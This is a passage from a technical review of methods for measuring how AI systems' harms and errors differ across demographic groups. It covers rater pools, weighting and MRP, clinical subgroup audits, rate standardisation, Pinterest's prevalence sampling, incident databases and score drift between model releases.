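Later studies have also found group differences, but often not the same ones. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 raters, in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 AI-generated images. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 means no difference. The figure was 0.55 for women over men and 0.503 for the youngest raters over the oldest. Homan and colleagues, by contrast, had found a clear effect of age and no clear overall difference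 between Black and White raters. This may be partly because people react differently to images than to text. Rastogi and colleagues favoured images on which trained raters had disagreed, so the gaps may be smaller for ordinary content.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed four datasets of hateful or offensive language. In the two they analysed in full, no demographic characteristic had a clear effect by itself once the model included a term for each rater's strictness. One of the two was POPQUORN, whose creators had reported such effects from a model without that term. The dataset has 13,036 ratings from only 262 people, so the earlier result may have come from treating each person's ratings as independent.

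Some interactions remained. In POPQUORN, for example, the number of hateful words in a comment affected older raters' scores more than younger raters'. To test whether such patterns would recur with new people, Maurer and colleagues randomly split the 4,309 raters of D3CODE, a dataset covering 21 countries, into two similar halves. Only about half of the effects appeared in both, so a developer should confirm a difference between rater groups with new raters before acting on it. The other effects may still be real, because the method deliberately shrinks weak effects towards zero, and a small effect could easily pass the threshold in one half and miss it in the other.

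People sometimes see less harm in content about their own group than outsiders do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group a text targets with ratings from people outside it. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than insiders did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic.

### How much disagreement demographics explain

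Demographics account for a small share of the disagreement between individual raters. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo fitted multilevel models to eight safety datasets in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026). Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the variance between raters by 5.25% on average, and by 7.4% in the larger part of DICES. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a stricter measure, the share of all disagreement about the same item. No single attribute explained more than 6.2% of it in any of three datasets, or more than 1.7% in DICES.

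Even when these shares are small, the gaps between groups can be sizeable, as with the variance shares in MAIHDA. Suppose 35% of one group and 45% of an equally large group call an answer harmful. Group membership then explains 0.05²/(0.4 × 0.6), or about 1%, of the variance in their judgments. Knowing a person's group barely helps predict their judgment, but surveying only one group instead of only the other would change the harm rate by 10 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in AI models that predict ratings. Giving a model the rater's demographics barely improved its predictions for individuals but did improve its estimates for groups and the whole population, because individual quirks average out while group differences remain.

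A rater's country can matter as well. Saakyan and colleagues sorted raters into four quadrants of a world map of cultural values, according to whether their countries lean traditional or secular and whether they stress survival or self-expression. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items were probably unsafe according to exactly one quadrant, so a pool without that quadrant would have passed them. The share falls to about 3% if "probably" means a probability of 70% instead of 50%. Some of these items must be due to chance, because a quadrant needed only three raters to be included. Shuffling raters at random among the quadrants would show how many.

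### Weighting a rater pool

When a rater pool doesn't match the population, survey statisticians weight each type of rater as they would an oversampled group, by population share over pool share. They call this poststratification. Suppose 100 raters judge one answer from a chatbot:

| Raters | Share of population | Number in pool | Called it harmful | Weight | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
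| Women under 50 | 28% | 40 | 20 (50%) | 0.70 | 52% |
| Men under 50 | 28% | 50 | 15 (30%) | 0.56 | 28% |
| Women 50 and over | 23% | 8 | 6 (75%) | 2.88 | 65% |
| Men 50 and over | 21% | 2 | 0 (0%) | 10.50 | 40% |

Weighting lowers the share of the pool that called the answer harmful from 41% to 40%, but it counts each of the two older men as 10.5 people. By the earlier formula for unequal weights, the 100 raters provide only as much information as 31 equally weighted raters.

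*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that turns such weights into copies of ratings, so that developers can train an AI judge on the adjusted data with ordinary software. PAIR multiplies the weights by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers and repeats each rating that many times. In the paper's example, half the population is type A and half is type B, but each tweet has six ratings from A and three from B, so the weights are 0.75 for A and 1.5 for B. Multiplying by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so every B rating appears twice. The tweet then has 12 ratings, but they carry only as much information as eight independent ratings.

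Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets using two types of simulated raters, A and B, with B more likely to object. Unbalanced rater pools hardly affected a classifier's accuracy, but they moved its predicted probabilities away from the share of people who objected. PAIR corrected this almost completely for offensive language. It didn't help with hate speech, which was rarer (16.7% of ratings), except on tweets that had split the original raters nearly evenly. The simulated types differed by a fixed amount on almost every tweet, a much more regular pattern than real ratings show.

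Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) deals better with sparse cells. It first fits a regression to the ratings, then averages the predictions using population shares:

log[p_c / (1 − p_c)] = β₀ + a_age(c) + b_sex(c) + …

population estimate = Σ_c P_c p_c.

Here p_c is the probability that a rater in cell c calls the answer harmful, and P_c is the cell's share of the population. The effects a and b come from normal distributions whose spread the model estimates, so the model partially pools categories with few raters. When raters judge many answers, the model also needs an effect for each rater and each answer, like those of Homan and colleagues.

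The last column of the table shows the simplest version of the idea, which uses ordinary logistic regression without pooling. The regression predicts 40% for older men, because women over 50 object more often than younger women, which suggests that age raises objections among men too. Weighting the four estimates by population share gives 46%. The 6-point difference from the weighted figure comes mainly from how each method treats two men.

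An analyst can see directly how much a weighted average depends on each respondent's answer, but can't do so with a typical model that uses multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, calculate approximate weights for each respondent, which hold for small changes in the answers. They applied the method to a survey of 4,364 married women recruited through Twitter, of whom 46% had kept their surname. MRP lowered the national estimate to 29%. Raking, which adjusts weights until the sample matches the population on each attribute separately, lowered it to 26%. The new weights showed that MRP had matched the population well on single attributes but poorly on combinations of education and decade of marriage, where raking did better. Raking had a larger standard error,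 about 2.1 points against 1.6 for MRP. A developer could use the same check to see whether a weighted rater pool matches the population's share of older men, as well as its shares of older people and of men.

### Sending labels to the groups an AI predicts worst

Recruiting more raters from cells with few raters is better than weighting, but it costs money. AI models can't simply replace human raters. Saakyan and colleagues asked four language models to predict the verdicts of each cultural quadrant, and on D3CODE none consistently did better than always answering "unsafe".

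*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) presents a method that uses an AI annotator's errors to decide whose ratings to collect. The AI first rates every text. The method then collects some human ratings at random and trains a second model to predict the AI's squared error from a rater's age, gender and education. It collects more ratings in batches, choosing each with a probability proportional to the predicted error, and updates the predictions after every batch. Finally, it combines the AI and human ratings as in prediction-powered inference, dividing by the selection probabilities to correct for the uneven sampling.

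The researchers tested this on POPQUORN's ratings of politeness and offensiveness, using GPT-5.2 as the annotator in their main results. It was worst at predicting raters aged 50 and over. These are the average errors in the estimated group ratings, in percentage points:

| Method | Politeness, 50 and over | Politeness, all age groups | Offensiveness, 50 and over | Offensiveness, all age groups |
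|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with a few examples, no correction | 16.3 | 7.5 | Over 24 | 14.2 |
| Human labels chosen uniformly | 13.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Human labels chosen adaptively | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

For politeness, the adaptive method collected an average of 12.2 labels from the oldest group instead of 9.2, and that group's error fell by 2.4 points. But the averages cover three age groups, so the error for the two younger groups must have risen from about 2.7 to 5.0 points. By the same calculation, their error for offensiveness rose from about 3.0 to 6.4 points, while the oldest group's fell by 0.4. One likely reason is that the method allocates labels based on the squared error. Neyman allocation would use the square root of that quantity and move fewer labels. Dividing by unequal selection probabilities also adds noise.

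Mehrotra and colleagues say they aimed for gains in particular groups rather than a method that is better overall. Even so, the evidence for human correction is much stronger than the evidence for adaptive selection. They did not test a fixed minimum number of labels for each age group, which would be simpler and might work as well.

### What weighting cannot repair

Giordano and colleagues state two conditions for adjusting a sample to a population. The first, overlap, requires every kind of person in the population to have some chance of appearing in the sample. If the two older men in the example had not taken part, their weight would be 21% divided by zero, so plain weighting would fail visibly. The regression would still predict a rate for older men, 56%, by adding the age effect it found among women to the rate for younger men. The population estimate would then be 51%, compared with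 46% when the two men are included. A report should therefore show the number of raters in each cell next to any MRP estimate.

The second condition, invariance, requires raters to answer as the people they represent would, once the analysis adjusts for the raters' recorded characteristics. People who sign up to rate offensive content for pay may be more tolerant of it than others of the same age and sex. Maurer and colleagues found that raters' attitudes, such as how much they care about protecting others from harm, predicted ratings more consistently than demographics did. Weighting by age and sex does not correct for a pool of raters with unusual attitudes of this kind.

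Weighting can even make the bias worse. Suppose the raters over 50 in the example object 10 percentage points less often than other people their age. They make up 10% of the pool, so they lower the unweighted objection rate by 1 point. Weighting raises their share to 44%, so they lower the weighted rate by 4.4 points. A developer could not detect this from the pool's ratings alone. They would have to show some of the same answers to a probability sample of the population and compare the two sets of ratings within each age band.

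## Audits on existing records and other explanations for a gap

Some evaluations need no raters. Hospital records show which patients later died or returned, so an auditor can run a risk model on old records and count its missed cases and false alarms in each group. A development team can repeat the audit at every checkpoint because the records stay the same. However, the auditor is limited to the patients and measurements in the records.

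This kind of reporting is most developed in medicine, but is uncommon even there. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 validation studies of 252 commercial AI products for radiology. Researchers broke down their patients by sex, age or ethnicity in 392 of the studies, but also reported results for those groups in only 77. Newer studies were no more likely to do so. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found no fairness metrics in any of 45 prominent papers on heart disease and COVID-19 models.

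Walston and colleagues also calculate how far a group's detection rate could fall below the overall rate. If a product detects a share S of all cases and a group makes up a share x of all cases, the group's detection rate could be as low as 1 − (1 − S)/x, because every missed case might belong to that group. With an overall rate of 84%, the rate for women could be as low as 66% if they make up 47% of cases. For a group that makes up 14%, it could be zero.

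### How many patients an audit needs

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit procedure on simulated patients, for whom they knew the truth. The simulation covers 16 diseases, 15 single attributes such as income and insurance, and three pairs of attributes. They measured the gap between groups as the larger of two differences, one in the share of ill patients the model detects and the other in the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags.

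The 18 attributes and pairs divide the patients into 78 groups. The median group has 308 patients held out from training, and the smallest, uninsured Black people, has 30. Roy and colleagues write that detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power takes about 8,000 patients per group. Their power table lists 73% power at 8,000 and 88% at 12,000, which would put 80% at about 9,500. None of the 78 groups has even 8,000. The same table lists 1.6 points as the minimum detectable difference for 8,000 patients, which can't be right if an audit of that size would miss a 5-point gap 27% of the time.

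Only ill patients count towards a detection rate, so Roy and colleagues also calculate a minimum detectable difference from the number of ill patients in each attribute's smallest group:

| Attribute | Ill patients in smallest group | Minimum detectable difference (points) | Average largest gap (points) | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and insurance | 3 | 102 | 70.3 | Not tested |
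| Race | 9 | 60 | 27.4 | 11 of 16 |
| Age | 30 | 33 | 11.3 | 0 of 16 |
| Food security | 123 | 16 | 18.5 | 16 of 16 |
| Sex | 149 | 15 | 3.4 | 0 of 16 |

The paper warns that the age result is not evidence of equal performance, since the audit could not reliably detect a gap smaller than 33 points. That warning is sound, but the minimum detectable gaps look too high. The observed gap was below the minimum for 12 of the 15 single attributes, yet seven of those 12 had significant gaps in all 16 diseases. One likely reason is that the significance tests pooled three simulated cohorts. The tests could also detect differences in false alarms, for which there are more data.

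The 70-point gap for race and insurance is probably exaggerated, because it is the largest among 14 groups, the smallest of which has only three ill patients.

### Audits of real hospital records

Small numbers cause the same problem in real records. Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, tested a model that predicts deaths in intensive care on 4,400 stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. Combining ethnicity, gender and insurance produced 30 groups of 9 to 817 patients, with a median of five deaths per group. The model detected 80.5% of deaths among Black patients. It detected 17 of 18 among Black women with Medicare and 2 of 5 among Black women in the "other" insurance category. The 95% Wilson intervals for those two rates, 74% to 99% and 12% to 77%, overlap slightly.

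Al Noman and colleagues argue that averages for a single attribute also hide differences between larger groups. Their evidence is better for false alarms than for missed deaths. Among four large groups of White patients, detection rates ranged from 68.3% to 78.2%. With 41 to 101 deaths per group, chance alone would typically produce a range of about 10 points. Far more patients survived than died, so chance would produce a smaller range in false-alarm rates. Those rates ranged from 15.3% to 23.0% in the same groups, about twice the range expected from chance.

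An audit's result also depends on which type of error it measures. When the researchers reweighted the training data, false alarms fell almost to zero in every group, but the model then detected only about 15% to 45% of deaths, depending on ethnicity. An audit of false alarms alone would have rated this version best. Error rates can also be high in every group even when the gaps between groups are small. In *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026), an audit of 62,285 records, the largest gap in missed cases was 3.4 percentage points, but the model missed 37% to 41% of readmitted patients in every racial group.

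Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, used records to test whether training can reduce such errors. Their models predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed, using 160,016 visits to the same Boston hospital and 22,222 to a children's hospital. One method minimized the highest rate of missed admissions in any group, and another corrected predicted risks that were too high or too low for a group. The researchers applied each method to single attributes and to intersectional groups. These are the averages across intersectional groups:

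| Measure | No debiasing | Single attributes | Intersectional groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed admissions, first hospital | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| Calibration error, first hospital | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, children's hospital | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |

At the children's hospital, intersectional debiasing lowered missed admissions from 10.8% to 10.2%. Overall accuracy barely changed, apart from a small loss of precision at the children's hospital.

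Most of the reported p-values are below 0.001, but they come from 100 random splits of the same visits, so they establish only that the improvement recurs across splits, not that it would recur with new patients. Lett and colleagues also left out groups that made up less than 0.1% of visits. That cutoff is about 160 visits at the first hospital but only 22 at the children's hospital, of which roughly four would be admissions. For non-Hispanic American Indian and Alaska Native boys at the children's hospital, missed admissions fell from 13.4% to 10.3%, with 95% intervals of 0% to 32% and 0% to 29%. Requiring a minimum number of admissions per group would be better than requiring a minimum share of visits.

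### Crude and standardised rates

Even with plenty of data, a gap need not mean that the model handles similar cases differently. Suppose a model makes errors in 2% of mild cases and 10% of severe ones, whichever group the patient belongs to. In group A 20% of cases are severe, and in group B 60% are. The crude rates, which are simply errors divided by cases, are

A: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

B: 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%.

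Direct standardisation recalculates both rates for the same mix of cases:

standardised rate for g = Σ_k w_k h_gk,

where h_gk is the group's error rate at severity k and w_k is that severity's share in a chosen standard population. If the groups are equally large and the standard is the two combined, 40% of cases are severe. Both standardised rates are then 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%, and the 3.2-point gap disappears.

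Health statisticians use standardisation mainly to adjust for age. Katanoda, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Age Standardization in Health Statistics*, trace the idea to 1844 and its first official use to England and Wales in 1883. They warn that a single standardised figure can hide different trends at different ages.

Standardising can reveal a harm as well as remove a gap. Thurber, Thandrayen and colleagues (2021), in *Reflection on modern methods*, compared death rates among Indigenous and non-Indigenous Australians. In 2016 the Indigenous rate was higher in every age group, but the crude rate was lower because the Indigenous population is much younger:

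| Deaths per 100,000 people | Indigenous | Non-Indigenous | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 414 | 665 | 0.62 |
| Standardised to the Indigenous population | 418 | 204 | 2.05 |
| Standardised to the Australian population | 908 | 565 | 1.61 |

The two standards give different results because the ratio between the groups varies with age. It is highest among young and middle-aged adults, who are weighted more heavily under the Indigenous standard. Thurber and colleagues object to the usual Australian standard because it gives a rate more than twice what Indigenous people actually experience and treats the majority's age structure as normal. They recommend publishing the rate for each age group and using the Indigenous standard where a single figure is necessary.

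### Accurate predictions with unequal errors

A model that predicts as well as its inputs allow can still have different error rates in different groups because their case mixes differ. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that this will generally happen, however much data the model learns from.

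Suppose every patient has a true risk of either 10% or 60%, and the model identifies the risk correctly and flags everyone at 60%. In group A, 20% of patients are at high risk, and in group B, 60% are. Among 1,000 patients in A, 200 fall ill and the model misses 80 of them, or 40%. Among 1,000 in B, 400 fall ill and it misses 40, or 10%. The false-alarm rates are 10% in A and 40% in B. The model treats patients with the same risk identically, yet the miss rates and the false-alarm rates each differ by 30 percentage points between the groups.

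Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs, diagrams of which variables influence which, to work out when a gap should disappear. This is a simplified version of their results:

| How the groups differ | Cases to compare |
|---|---|
| One has more severe cases, but equal severity carries equal risk | Those with the same recorded characteristics |
| Equal severity carries a higher risk in one group | Those with the same predicted risk |
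| The disease is commoner in one group but causes the same symptoms | Those with the same true outcome |
| The disease causes different symptoms in each group | Those with the same predicted risk |

Comparing groups by predicted risk works only if the model uses group membership and predicts as well as possible for every group, while comparing them by outcome works only if the model does not use group membership.

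Their controlled evaluation weights each record in the whole population by the probability that it belongs to the group being tested, given the characteristic to control for. It then subtracts the weighted population's error rate from the group's own. In the severity example, with two equally large groups, a mild case has a one in three chance of coming from B and a severe case has a three in four chance. With those weights, 60% of the population's cases are severe, as in B. The weighted error rate is 6.8%, the same as B's, so the difference is zero.

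This statistic can understate a real difference because the comparison population includes the group itself. If B's error rate in severe cases were 14% instead of 10%, its overall rate would be 9.2%, which is 0.6 points above the weighted population's 8.6%. With B's mix of cases, A's rate would be 6.8%, which is 2.4 points below B's. Pfohl and colleagues describe weights for comparing two groups directly, but these can become extreme when few cases in the two groups are similar.

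In another test of the method, on Californian census records, recorded characteristics explained more of the gaps between ethnic groups when a model predicted income than when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance. Nobody knows the true causal structure of those records, so the result does not show why the groups differed.

The method can also hide a badly trained model. Suppose the model fails on severe cases because the developer collected few of them. Controlling for severity removes the gap between A and B, even though more data on severe cases would prevent many errors, mostly in B. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation does not necessarily distinguish this kind of error from an unavoidable one.

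An auditor who assumes the wrong cause may get no warning. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic to test whether a gap came from misleading inputs or from wrongly recorded outcomes. It was right in all 144 simulated cases when they specified which inputs to examine. When the cause was misleading inputs but they had it examine unrelated ones, it was wrong in all 48 cases and reported no material disparity in 36 of them.

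### People and outcomes missing from the records

Everything so far assumes that the records represent the people the model will serve. If entry into the records depends on both the outcome and the group, a model's predictions can look accurate in an audit but be badly wrong for those people. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the records include 80% of people without the outcome in each group, but 50% of people with the outcome in one group and 25% in the other. If the true risk is 40% in both groups, the recorded risk is 29% in the first and 17% in the second. A model that learned these figures would pass an audit on the same records while underestimating the second group's risk by 23 points.

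The recorded outcome can also be the wrong one for the purpose. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a case in which an algorithm predicted healthcare costs equally well for Black and White patients. But the algorithm used cost as a stand-in for need, so it gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients, a gap that an audit of the cost predictions would have missed.

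Treatment can also distort outcomes. If doctors successfully treat the patients a model flags, fewer of them fall ill and the model may seem to overestimate risk, as *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) points out. A gap could then appear only because doctors treat one group more often.

Incomplete records can cause a model to make real errors. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, an asthma model's error rate was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for the others. Relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorest quarter and 24% of the rest. Adjusting the comparison for missing records might shrink the gap in error rates, but the model would still make just as many mistakes about poor children.

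### What adjustment can explain away

The same objection applies to the severity example. The model gets 68 of every 1,000 cases wrong in group B and 36 of every 1,000 in group A, whatever the standardised rates are.

Severity may also result from disadvantage. Suppose B's patients are sicker because they could not afford earlier care, and that with A's access they would have had A's mix of cases. B's error rate would then have been 3.6%, so poor access accounts for 3.2 of the 6.8 points. Adjusting for severity removes those 3.2 points of harm from the comparison.

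Choosing what to adjust for is therefore partly a moral decision. *Variation in Opioid Agonist Dosing in Clinical Trials by Race and Ethnicity* distinguishes "allowable" differences, which the analyst considers fair and adjusts for, from "nonallowable" ones, which stay in the estimated gap. *Associations of Individual- and Neighborhood-Level Factors with Racial and Ethnic Disparities* applies the US Institute of Medicine's definition of a disparity, which counts clinical need as allowable. Adjusting for clinical need makes sense when studying whether equally ill patients receive equal care, but not when studying why one group is more ill.

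Adjusting for where people receive care is harder to defend. *Propensity score analysis for health care disparities* cites research in which adjusting for the hospital substantially reduced the gap between Black and White patients after emergency surgery. This reduction suggests that differences between hospitals cause much of the gap, which helps identify where to intervene, but the adjusted gap doesn't measure the amount of harm.

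There is a similar dispute over whether to adjust ratings of doctors for their patients' poverty. *Adjustment for Social Risk Factors in a Measure of Clinician Quality* reports that one side would adjust by default when the arguments are balanced, to be fair to doctors who treat poorer patients. The other side opposes adjusting measures of health outcomes, because expecting more bad outcomes among poor patients can perpetuate the inequality. But never adjusting can also hide a large inequality, as the crude Australian death rates did.

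In the severity example, each figure answers a different question:

| Figure | A | B | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude rate | 3.6% | 6.8% | How often does the model make errors in each group? |
| Rate by severity | 2% mild, 10% severe | 2% mild, 10% severe | Does the model do equally well on equally severe cases? |
| Standardised rate | 5.2% | 5.2% | Would the groups' rates differ if they had the same mix of cases? |

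A developer comparing checkpoints needs all three. The case mix stays the same when the records are fixed, but it can still make a gap widen. If the error rate in severe cases rises from 10% to 12% in both groups at the next checkpoint, A's crude rate rises to 4.0% and B's to 8.0%. The crude gap widens from 3.2 to 4.0 points, while the standardised gap stays at zero. The developer can conclude that the model got worse on severe cases in both groups, and that fixing this would help B more. Halving the original 10% error rate in severe cases would lower A's crude rate by 1 point and B's by 3.

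## Monitoring of released systems and developers' published reports

People ask a released model things that no test set or old record contains, so a developer has to sample real traffic to find out how often the model harms a group in practice. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, does similar sampling every day, though it measures how often users see posts that break its rules, not what a chatbot writes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in enough detail to copy.

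### A daily sample at Pinterest

Pinterest estimates prevalence, the share of a day's views that went to rule-breaking posts:

prevalence = Σ_j C_j Y_j / Σ_j C_j,

where C_j is the number of views of post j, and Y_j is 1 if the post breaks a given rule and 0 if it does not. A post that nobody saw counts for nothing.

Violations are rare, so a simple random sample would contain few of them. Pinterest instead draws a probability sample that favours posts with many views and a high risk score s_j from its existing safety models. The chance p_j of drawing post j is proportional to C_j(s_j + ε), where the small constant ε keeps every post's chance above zero. The estimate then divides by those chances:

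estimate = Σ_i (C_i Y_i / p_i) / Σ_i (C_i / p_i).

Suppose 1% of views go to high-risk posts, which have ten times the risk score of other posts. Violations make up 30% of those views and 0.1% of the rest, so the overall prevalence is 0.4%. A simple random sample of 10,000 views would contain about 40 violations. A sample of the same size weighted by risk score would contain about 284, of which 275 would come from high-risk posts. Each of those 275 counts a tenth as much as the other nine, so the estimate is still 0.4%, but its standard error is about 0.04 percentage points instead of 0.06.

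In three of Pinterest's policy areas, using the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. Relying on the score too heavily makes the estimate less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power in a simulation, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few unlikely draws with very large weights dominated the result. A risk score that gets worse over time also widens the interval but does not bias the estimate.

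Pinterest labels the sampled posts with a language model that can read images and text and follows a written version of the policy. It launches a measurement only after checking the model against human reviewers and a gold set, a collection of posts labelled by its policy experts. After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample, and the team periodically tests the model on a new gold set.

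Pinterest can use the same labeled sample to estimate prevalence for many segments, such as a country or a part of the app. It stores each sampled post's views from each segment, and replacing C_i in the formula with the segment's own views gives that segment's prevalence without any new labels. The estimates are less precise for small segments. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can usually detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in an area's average prevalence from one week to the next. A segment with 1% of the views has roughly a hundredth of the effective sample, so its prevalence would have to change by 50% to 65% for Pinterest to detect the change as reliably.

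### Errors in the labels

Rare harms are very sensitive to false alarms by the labelling model. If it catches a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless posts, then

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence).

If 0.1% of posts are harmful, r (the share of harmful posts that are flagged) is 90% and f (the share of harmless posts that are flagged) is 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, and about half of the flagged posts are harmless. Dobi and colleagues can correct for this with (measured − f)/(r − f), but they normally publish the uncorrected figure and apply the correction only when the errors become large enough to matter.

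Comparisons between groups can mislead if the false-alarm rate f differs between them. Suppose 0.5% of the answers about each of two groups are harmful and the labelling model catches 90% of them. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers about group A and 0.5% of those about group B, the measured rates are 0.55% and 0.95%. The developer would see a large gap even though the true rates are equal. Detecting the difference between those two false-alarm rates with 80% power takes about 2,900 human-checked harmless answers per group, so an overall gold set of ordinary size would not reveal the problem.

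### What carries over to chatbot traffic

The sampling method is easy to apply to chatbots. Most chatbot answers have one reader, so C_j is 1 and the chance of selection depends only on the risk score. A developer could run a lightweight classifier over all conversations, sample the suspicious ones more heavily and correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. User complaints can't replace this sampling, since Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports.

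The breakdown by group is harder. The segments Dobi and colleagues name are the part of the app, the viewer's country and the age of the content, all of which Pinterest logs. A chatbot company can use a language model to label which group a conversation is about, but it usually does not know the user's ethnicity or disability, and it may know the user's age only from what the user entered. Guessing a user's group from their name introduces errors. The company could ask a random sample of users which groups they belong to, but those who answer may differ from those who refuse.

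Traffic also changes when a developer releases a new model. If the new release attracts more medical questions from older users, the harm rate for that group can rise even if the model handles every question as well as before. Hospital records have the same case-mix problem, but a developer can correct for it unusually well by keeping the sampled prompts with their selection probabilities and running them through the old release, the new one and the checkpoints in between. This gives a harm rate in real use for each group and checkpoint, which no fixed test set provides. The method doesn't work for long conversations, because what the user types next depends on the earlier model's answers.

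Published research on how chatbots treat different users mostly relies on experiments. In 2024 OpenAI compared ChatGPT's answers to the same requests from users with different first names. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a method that also varies an attribute or a first name in otherwise identical questions, then rewrites the questions to find those where the answers differ most. This method is good at uncovering problems, for example in questions about parental care, but it cannot show how common they are because it selects the questions that produce the largest differences.

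### Incidents have no denominator

Journalists and volunteers have recorded thousands of harms from AI systems in public databases. In *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) used a language model to identify who was harmed in 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and found 1,513 harmed subjects. Age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender, although risk assessments that consider intersections cover almost only race and gender. The researchers also report that harm was amplified up to three times for adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites.

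These are findings about recorded harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, compare the problem with counting cases of a disease when nobody knows the size of the population or how many cases go unreported. A count of incidents mixes three things:

incidents recorded = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded.

An invented example shows how misleading the count can be:

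| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 2 million |
| Harms per 10,000 uses | 1 | 3 |
| Harms | 1,000 | 600 |
| Share recorded | 1% | 0.5% |
| Incidents recorded | 10 | 3 |

Group A has more than three times as many recorded incidents, but each use is three times as dangerous for group B.

The share of harms recorded differs between groups. According to Mengesha and colleagues, databases favour sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking victims with resources and a public voice, and they miss slow or diffuse harms to marginalised people. That probably explains part of the result for political elites, since the press is more likely to cover a faked video of a politician than a wrongly refused loan. The number of reports per incident also depends on press attention. The AI Incident Database's *Adolescent girls* page lists 57 reports for one incident, in which someone made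 fake nude images of students at a New Jersey high school. Bogucka and colleagues avoid most of this problem by counting harmed subjects instead of reports. But they found only about 1.3 subjects per incident, so an incident with hundreds of victims may count for little more than an incident with one.

Collecting more incidents does not supply the denominator needed to calculate a rate of harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classifies 1,331 incidents involving children. These are a good source of harms to test for, but they do not give a rate per child or per conversation. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which also sorts the database by harmed group, warns that its figures do not represent AI harm in general.

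Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm people in the United States had with chatbots, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the idea or failed to discourage it. They relied mainly on OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in the OECD's incident monitor, after removing duplicates | 1 | 3 |
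| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

The researchers estimate that the number of harmful conversations rose while their share of all conversations fell. The estimates are rough, because the researchers assumed that every chatbot has the same kind of users and makes the same mistakes as ChatGPT. After allowing for errors in the inputs, they put the probability that use rose and the harmful share fell at 59%, and the probability that the harmful share rose at 10%. The remaining 31% covers outcomes too close to classify.

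The calculation also does not separate users by age, although most of the publicised deaths involved teenagers. Suppose teenagers had 5% of the 2025 conversations and the harmful share of their conversations had risen from 60% to 90%. The overall share would still be 33% if the share for everyone else had fallen to 30%. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers separately, but that would require the companies to publish figures by age.

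### How long a published score stays valid

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much test scores change between releases, using three generations each of the open models Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. These were finished models, not checkpoints within one training run. Each model answered the same 200 items from each of five tests, in three prompt wordings.

Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points between consecutive generations, and 19 of the 40 changes were declines. The researchers calculated that chance alone would have produced an average change of about 2.2 points if the models had stayed the same. This calculation treats the three wordings as independent samples, so it may understate the noise.

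The overall average combines tests with very different results. The average change was 14.6 points on BBQ, the multiple-choice test described earlier, but only 4.5 on CrowS-Pairs. With 200 items, a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 5 points if the samples are separate. Chance alone would then produce an average change of about 4 points. Using the same items for every model and averaging over wordings both reduce that noise, but the study does not show by how much. The CrowS-Pairs changes could therefore be mostly noise, but the BBQ changes are much too large for that.

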